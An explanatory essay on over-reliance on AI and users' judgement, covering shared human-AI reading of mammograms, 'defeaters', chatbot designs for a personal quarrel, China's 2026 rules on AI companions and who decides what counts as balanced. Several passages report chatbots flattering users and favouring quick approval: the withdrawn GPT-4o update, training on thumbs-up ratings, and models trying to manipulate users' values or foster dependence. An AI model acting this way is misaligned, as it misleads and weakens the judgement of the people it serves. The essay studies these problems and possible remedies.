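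One example of a safeguard against over-reliance comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a study of 55,581 women, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) compared this with one radiologist and an AI system working independently. The radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, and the two radiologists found 250. The radiologist read every image herself instead of correcting the AI's readings, so she kept practising her skill.

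This arrangement works because either reader can flag a cancer. If each independently spots 80% of cancers, together they spot 1 − 0.2² = 96%. But two readers also raise more false alarms. If each independently flags 5% of healthy women, together they flag 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, who then need to be examined again. With a chatbot, a similar division of labour might be to write one's own account of the strike and then ask the chatbot what is missing. This extends Buijsman and colleagues' argument to a use they don't test.

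For jobs that can't be split this way, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI, as pilots have to do. They cite students who wrote good comments on each other's work with AI prompts, but shorter and more generic ones after the prompts stopped. This suggests that the students had come to depend on the prompts without learning the skill. Buijsman and colleagues know of no results showing whether such practice would help people notice when an AI fails.

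They also propose building in "defeaters", pieces of information that, unlike a general warning, give a user a specific reason to doubt a particular output. For example, a system could warn a doctor that a patient is unlike anyone in its training data. In another of their examples, NarxCare, software that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids is addicted, counts painkillers bought for pets, so a second program could point out prescriptions from vets.

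A chatbot could similarly show users a notice that its training data contained very little text about Srinagar, if its developer had measured this. Buijsman and colleagues admit that evidence for defeaters is still lacking. People would also learn to ignore alerts if there were too many. And a defeater is useless if the user can't safely act on it. For example, doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises get labelled as overprescribers and may lose their licence.

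### Ruth's question under three designs

Suppose that Ruth types, "Maya cancelled dinner on my birthday. Was that selfish?"

| Design | What the chatbot replies | What it asks of Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | Cancelling was inconsiderate, and Ruth deserves better | To remember that the chatbot knows only what she has typed |
| Several views | Some people would feel let down, some would first ask what had happened, and some would never hold one evening against an old friend | To work out which view fits Maya, and not just pick the one that suits her mood |
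| Questions first | What does Ruth think happened? Has Maya cancelled before? Is anything difficult going on in her life? | A few minutes, honest answers, and the patience to wait for an opinion |

The verdict is quickest, but it leaves all the checking to Ruth when she is hurt and least likely to do it. The several views introduce an idea she might not have thought of, that friendship isn't always something to assess, but they add nothing to what she knows about Maya.

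Asking Ruth questions is the only design likely to make her remember that Maya's mother is ill, but the questions also steer her. If the chatbot asked only whether Maya had let her down before, Ruth would end up with a list of grievances that felt like her own conclusion. The questions in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment were about plans for writing tasks, so it is a guess that similar questions would help with a quarrel.

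None of these designs suits every question. Daniel, who wanted the address of a bicycle shop, would rightly find the system's questions absurd. A system that asked them only when an answer involved a judgement would have to recognise such cases, and the newcomer's question about grocery shops in Cambridge shows that this isn't always easy.

### What developers can test and train

Developers could measure over-reliance before they release a model, as they already measure its skill at mathematics. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors in a model's answers and comparing how often people accept them with how often they accept correct answers. Testers could also record whether people open the sources and how much they change a draft before using it. For personal advice, where nobody can plant a clear error, testers would have to ask people days or weeks later how things had turned out.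 Such tests need many participants and would delay releases.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o without a test of this kind and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had begun to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy.

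Developers can test for sycophancy by asking a question many times with opposite hints and counting how often the verdict changes. They can then train the model to give the same verdict whatever the hint. If they overdo this training, the model could contradict people who are right.

Testing catches flattery after training has produced it. A more ambitious remedy is to train models for people's long-term interests and give less weight to their immediate approval. Suppose users rate a flattering reply 0.9 on the day and 0.4 a month later, and a frank reply 0.6 and then 0.8. If the later rating makes up a share k of the reward and the first rating makes up the rest, the frank reply earns the higher reward when 0.6 + 0.2k is greater than 0.9 − 0.5k. This requires k to be above about 0.43, so giving later ratings only a small weight would still favor the flattering reply.

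Later ratings are hard to collect because most people won't answer a question about last month's chat. They also wouldn't reveal the mistakes of people who adopt false beliefs and stay satisfied, as some users in Anthropic's study seemed to do.

Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call their version of this "positive alignment", meaning AI that actively supports human flourishing. They recognise that it could turn into paternalism, so they propose that users choose the goals. One person could ask for a system that supports her long-term aims, and another for one that just follows instructions. This is a research agenda, and they have no results yet showing that it works.

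### What the published rules say about users' judgement

Anthropic and OpenAI both address users' independence in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. This is partly because a model that nudges very many people in one direction could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who wants it without teaching them to program.

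Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, including by manipulation, selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. It should also avoid flattery and express uncertainty. Since October 2025, the document has included a section on supporting users' ties to other people instead of encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The ban on agendas applies more clearly to a case like Grok's instruction than to latent bias. A history of Seattle that dwells on wages involves selective emphasis, but it is doubtful whether an unintended slant counts as an agenda.

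Early tests of models against such standards have had mixed results. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour more relevant here, including whether models encourage learning and leave important decisions to the user, and found low to moderate support for users' agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but were worst at refraining from trying to manipulate users' values.

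Both evaluations used AI models as judges and predate Anthropic's current constitution, so they don't show how well current models follow the current rules. A company could also follow its rules perfectly even if the rules were poor.

### Other providers, other languages and human-made sources

Governments can use competition law or public funding to try to keep a variety of AI providers in business. Because several providers may still train similar models, some proposals call for models built on other languages and values. Shur-Ofry argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the narrowness of AI answers may matter particularly in Israel because of its distinctive language, culture and society. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with about 40% of its training text in languages other than English.

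A different language doesn't guarantee a wider range of views. Waight and colleagues' audits suggest that a model built mainly on the language of a country with little media freedom could replace an American slant with that country's official one. Many languages also have too little text online, and some communities don't want to supply more. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many Indigenous groups do not want developers to collect their data and opinions, and argues that they should be free to stay out.

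Protecting human-made sources would help both readers and future models. A government could fund local newspapers and archives, or help libraries keep collections of text that people wrote without AI. Readers could compare AI answers with these collections. In Castro and colleagues' simulations, work that people produced without AI also kept variety from disappearing. But the policy is untested, would cost public money, and would require someone to decide which newspapers to fund.

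*Epistemic Subordination* (2026) doubts that existing media law can guard against uniformity. Free-speech rights let people speak, and rules on media pluralism keep channels open to different voices, but both assume that diverse knowledge already exists and only needs a way to reach the public. The paper argues that generative AI has "no editorial gate to regulate and no discrete decision to review". This is true of a slant that nobody chose, but people do make decisions about system prompts and search rankings, and a regulator could examine them.

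### China's limits on designs that foster dependence

The most direct legal limits on dependence are in China. Rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not manipulate users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions that harm them, or offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

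Providers must also remind users about long sessions. Latham & Watkins reports that the reminder appears after every two hours of continuous use for people who show signs of dependence, whereas Just Security reports that it applies to every user. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

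The rules leave out most of the uses discussed here. They exclude question-answering, work and education services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so they wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives a slanted history of Seattle. They would probably cover a companion app that told Ruth every evening that Maya was selfish. In *Precise Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, a Chinese article, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules for unclear definitions and for identifying vulnerable people by a single criterion. The special protections are for minors and elderly people, so a lonely man of 35 gets less protection than a contented woman of 75. Dong and Wang would also consider users' mental condition.

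The same rules that limit dependence on chatbots also narrow the range of what chatbots can tell people. Training data must comply with "socialist core values", and providers may not generate content that promotes "historical nihilism", an official term for accounts that challenge the Communist Party's version of history. Another country could copy the limits on dependence without the ideological requirements. Those limits have been in force for less than three months, so it is too early to know whether they work.

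### Users may prefer what weakens their judgement

The people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment disliked the designs that best protected them from over-reliance, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them. A company that makes users answer questions first may therefore lose them to a rival whose AI agrees with them at once. Even a developer who cares about users' judgement has a reason to make these safeguards optional, and the people who turn them on may be those who need them least.

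Ruth could resolve some of this conflict herself by deciding in advance. When she is calm, she might set the chatbot to ask questions first whenever she complains about a friend. Laukkonen and colleagues would call this consented guidance, because she has authorised the system to hold her to her own aims. On the night of the cancelled dinner, she will want to switch the setting off. If she can do so with one click, it does little, but if she can't, the company is overruling an adult about her own friendship. A ten-minute wait before the change takes effect might be a fair compromise.

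A legal requirement would remove the commercial penalty, since every competitor would have to add the same step. But it would also impose that step on users who had good reason to defer, and the experiments don't yet show which steps are worth the trouble. Requiring companies to measure over-reliance and publish the results is easier to defend, because companies could still choose their own designs and users could still choose among products.

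### Who decides what counts as balanced

A developer who wants to leave the judgement to users still has to decide what to show them. Suppose again that the three views of the Seattle strike have 60%, 30% and 10% support, and that an answer about it is 300 words long. If each view gets equal space, 100 words, the least common view looks as popular as the others. If space is proportional to support, the views get 180, 90 and 30 words, and 30 words is too few for an argument. If the developer leaves out views held by less than 15% of people, users don't see the least common view at all.

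Each of these rules is defensible, but none is neutral. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* argues that methods for representing many views still define which ones are "in bounds", and so may silence marginal ones. The developer also has to decide whose opinions to count, because historians, Americans and residents of Seattle would probably divide differently over the strike.

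Developers could ask the public to set rules for a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and its partners had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles. The model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. Public input gave the rules a better claim to legitimacy, but voting favours popular principles, and someone still had to choose which people to ask.

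Letting users choose their own balance of views avoids a single rule, but they may exclude views they dislike. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many legitimate centres of oversight, so that a church, a trade union and a city could each set rules for the systems their members use. People could then compare the results. If all developers adopted the same rule, even an excellent one, everyone who asked about Seattle would get the same three views in the same proportions, and any view the rule missed would be missing everywhere.
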